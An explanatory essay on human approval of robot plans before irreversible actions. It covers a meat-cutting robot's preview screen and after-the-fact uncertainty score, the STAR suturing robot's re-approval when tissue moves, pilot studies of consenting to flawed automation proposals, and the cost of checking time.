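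Two automatic checks can stop the arm during the cut. An overhead camera system detects hands near the robot, and a force sensor detects when the blade meets something harder than meat. In tests without a knife attached, the camera system detected a hand 47 times out of 50 (94%, although the paper reports 96%).

The force sensor detected an artificial bone in all 20 trials, but the robot took an average of 2.1 seconds to stop after the blade touched the bone, and more than 4 seconds in three trials. Parekh and colleagues attribute the delay to the knife sliding over the bone. During the delay, the blade may leave the path that the worker approved.

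### An uncertainty score that comes too late

After the cut, the arm returns to its starting position and takes a second photograph. A clean cut should leave the meat roughly where it was, while a blade that catches on bone tends to drag the meat along. The software draws the smallest possible rectangle around the meat in each photograph and measures how far the four corners have moved. If *d* is their average movement in pixels, then

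uncertainty = tanh(β*d*) = (e^(β*d*) − e^(−β*d*)) / (e^(β*d*) + e^(−β*d*)).

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off towards 1. The designer chooses β to set how sensitive the score is. The paper gives no value for β, so suppose it is 0.05 per pixel. If the meat slides 10 pixels, β*d* is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.46. If it slides 40 pixels, β*d* is 2 and the uncertainty is 0.96. When the score goes above a preset threshold, the light turns red and the worker comes to inspect the meat.

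Doubling β would raise the score from 0.46 to 0.76 for the same movement, so the score isn't a calibrated probability of failure. Parekh and colleagues tested the score on cuts they had planned to run into bone, so their results can't show how often the light would turn red after a good cut.

The reported scores also don't follow the formula very closely. The last column below shows what tanh would give if β were set to match the result at 2.9 centimetres.

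| Movement of the meat | Reported uncertainty | Expected from tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2% | 0% |
| 1.1 cm | 12% | 19% |
| 1.5 cm | 22% | 25% |
| 2.9 cm | 46% | 46% |
| 4.5 cm | 93% | 65% |

The researchers measured these movements by hand, so the corners of the rectangle may have moved further than the meat appeared to. They may also have changed β between trials. Larger movements still gave higher scores, so the score could trigger a warning light, but workers should not take it literally if it is shown as a percentage.

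The bigger problem is that the robot shows its uncertainty only after it cuts the meat, whereas Tsai and colleagues suggested showing confidence before an irreversible action. The camera captures only the surface of the meat, so the planned line looks the same whether or not there is a bone underneath. The worker can reject a plan that looks wrong, but nothing on the screen shows how uncertain the robot is.

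The score also misses some bad cuts. If the planned line runs a centimetre too far into the lean meat, the blade passes through smoothly, the meat stays still and the light stays green. Only the preview protects against this kind of mistake, because a worker can catch it on the screen before the cut. The force sensor and the light respond to bone after the blade has reached it.

The robot could show some of its uncertainty earlier, for example by planning the same cut several times with slightly different colour thresholds and drawing all the resulting lines. The worker should look more closely where the lines spread out, because the boundary between fat and meat is unclear there. Finding a hidden bone would still take an X-ray or a butcher who knows where the bone usually runs.

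### What twenty experts thought

Parekh and colleagues demonstrated the system to ten experts in meat processing and ten in robotics. After each of four demonstrations, the experts rated the robot from 1 to 7 on safety, usefulness and how little monitoring it seemed to need.

| Demonstration | Task | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Manual safety | Slicing a pork loin | A person could press an emergency stop button |
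| Automatic safety | Slicing a pork loin | The robot stopped when it detected a hand or a hard object |
| Fully autonomous | Trimming a chop | The robot cut without showing its plan |
| Collaborative | Trimming a chop | The robot showed its plan, accepted corrections and reported its uncertainty after the cut |

On average, the experts rated the collaborative version higher than the fully autonomous one on all three questions. But the significance tests compared all four demonstrations at once, so the significant results could come mainly from the automatic stop, which 17 of the 20 experts preferred to the button. When the experts directly compared the two trimming demonstrations, they ranked them about equal.

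That lukewarm result makes some sense. The researchers added the light because they expect workers to be busy with other tasks while the robot cuts, but the robot can't start until someone comes back to look at the approval screen.

None of the questions tested whether the experts could tell what the robot was about to do, so the study didn't measure transparency directly. The researchers also left the screen out of their tests of individual components because they reasoned that drawing a line and tracking a mouse don't affect the robot's performance. But a worker's correction can make a plan better or worse. The paper doesn't report how many plans people corrected, or any case where the preview prevented a bad cut.

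### A suturing robot that asks again when the tissue moves

The meat robot's score could be more useful for the next cut than for the last. If a loin slides two centimetres during the first slice, the remaining lines on the screen will be in the wrong place, so the robot should take a new photograph and ask for approval again. A surgical robot already does something similar.

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two ends of an intestine together through small openings in the abdomen. Fluorescent markers on the tissue show where the stitching should begin and end. STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, measures the tissue in three dimensions and proposes two plans. One has stitches 3 millimetres apart, and the other adds stitches at the corners,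 where leaks are hard to prevent. The software discards any plan in which it predicts the tool will hit the tissue, and the operator chooses from the rest.

After each stitch, STAR checks the markers again. If any has moved more than 3 millimetres, it recommends a new plan for the operator to approve. A shift that large is more than half the size of the tool's jaw, so the old plan would put stitches in the wrong place.

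| | Artificial tissue | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Corrections by the operator | 20 | 29 |
| Stitches right at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average size of a correction | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm |

About one stitch in three needed correction in the pigs, although the operator had approved every plan. Saeidi and colleagues mention small planning errors, but also badly positioned tools, corners that were hard to reach and, in the pigs, swollen tissue and a tool that bent under pressure. An operator cannot tell from a drawing of evenly spaced stitches that the tool will bend.

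For the pigs, the operator therefore had to approve the plan and then each firing of the needle, once the tool was in position. This later check can catch problems that arose after the operator approved the plan. The paper doesn't separate corrections made before the needle fired from those made after a missed stitch, and it doesn't report how often operators rejected a plan, so it is unclear how much damage either approval prevented.

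A 34% correction rate also isn't bad by human standards. A surgeon sewed one pig by hand for comparison, and 9 of the 21 stitches (43%) needed repositioning. A missed stitch is less serious than a bad cut, because the operator can usually redo the stitch, though this does some extra damage to the tissue.

The review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance. According to the review, similar robots will probably take longer to come into use in chest surgery, where breathing moves the tissue and large blood vessels are close by. An approved plan would quickly go out of date there, and a misplaced cut could be fatal.

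### Pilots who approved plans they should have refused

Neither of these studies tested how often people approve a bad plan. Olson and Sarter (2001) did in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, an experiment with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry out the instructions, and the pilots could reject the proposals.

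Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

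The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots had more reason to be suspicious than on an ordinary flight, where most proposals are sound.

Olson (2001) gives an example of this last problem in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits the pilot entered earlier. The pilot confirms that the new runway is there but has no reason to check whether the limits are too.

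The same thing could happen with a pork chop. Suppose a worker rejects a plan because the line is too deep at the left end. When the new plan appears, they will probably look at the left end, see that it is now correct and press the button. If the software has also moved the right end, they may not notice.

Pilots could miss an error even when they looked in the right place. In a simulator experiment that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of those who opened the page with the relevant information missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another case, pilots were less likely to notice that they had been told to "descend" to a higher altitude when a system loaded the instructions automatically. They were less aware of their current altitude, and when the aircraft climbed, some assumed the autopilot was broken and tried to fix it.

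Experience didn't reliably help. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automated system behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their training but hadn't yet seen enough unusual situations to make up for it.

In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) reports that pilots missed more conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The second result is more surprising, since distrust might be expected to make people check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation used it less and were worse at predicting what it would do.

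Checking one line on a photograph is easier than reading numbers while flying a descent, so these results probably overstate how often meat workers would approve a bad cut. They still show that requiring approval protects people only if they can understand what they are approving.

### Making a bad plan easier to notice

Olson recommends that automated systems show what they will do and why, and draw attention to important changes with colour, brightness or sound. He also recommends graphics when people would otherwise have to combine several numbers in their heads. The meat robot already does this by drawing the planned cut on the photograph.

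The screen could show what has changed by keeping the rejected line in grey beside the new one and highlighting every part that moved. The highlight should stay until the worker responds to it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of changes in flight mode, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new mode on the main display. Those pilots weren't being asked to approve the changes, but a worker who glances away from the screen could also miss a brief highlight.

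The screen could also show how much lean meat a cut would remove by mistake. Suppose the line runs 5 millimetres too deep along 20 centimetres of a chop 2.5 centimetres thick. The robot would remove 0.5 × 20 × 2.5 = 25 cubic centimetres of lean meat, or roughly 26 grams. A worker might not notice 5 millimetres on a small screen, but would probably notice a shaded strip labelled "26 g of lean meat". The label will be wrong if the software mistakes lean meat for fat, or fat for lean meat, so the worker still needs a clear view of the photograph underneath.

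Asking a second person to approve the plan may add little. Olson notes that a second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation in a similar way. Likewise, if two workers look at the same photograph, neither can see a hidden bone. A colleague who had handled the meat and felt the bone would be more useful.

### How much time to spend checking

People also need time to check the plan. In the pigs, STAR took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 for surgery by hand. Planning took 8.5 of STAR's 62 minutes and supervision another 10.2. Much of the planning time went on moving the camera and calculating stitches, so it doesn't show how long operators spent studying each plan. Some of the remaining difference came from the robot's deliberately slow movements. An extra half hour under anaesthetic is a drawback, but it could be worthwhile if it prevented a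 leaking bowel.

Delays would be harder to accept in a meat plant. Suppose each robot cuts for 40 seconds and one worker looks after five robots. To keep them all busy, the worker has to load the meat and check the plan for the other four while the first is cutting, which leaves 10 seconds for each. With ten robots, it leaves about 4 seconds. Consent has no formal deadline, unlike a veto, but a queue of idle robots creates much the same time pressure that made pilots miss conflicts.

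A shorter check can also take more time for each bad cut it prevents. Suppose 2% of plans are bad, and a worker who checks each plan for 10 seconds catches 60% of the bad ones. Preventing one bad cut then takes 10 / (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ 833 seconds of checking, or about 14 minutes. If a 4-second check catches only 20%, preventing one bad cut takes 4 / (0.02 × 0.2) = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The 4-second check also lets through twice as many bad cuts as the 10-second check.

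Judging by these invented numbers, having a worker approve every cut is probably not worthwhile for pork chops. Few plants would spend 14 minutes of a worker's time to save 26 grams of lean meat, even though the cut can't be undone. The plant could let the robot trim ordinary chops by itself and ask for approval when the planned lines differ, when the meat has moved since the last photograph, or when the meat is expensive. In surgery, 14 minutes of checking would be worthwhile because one bad cut can injure or kill a patient.
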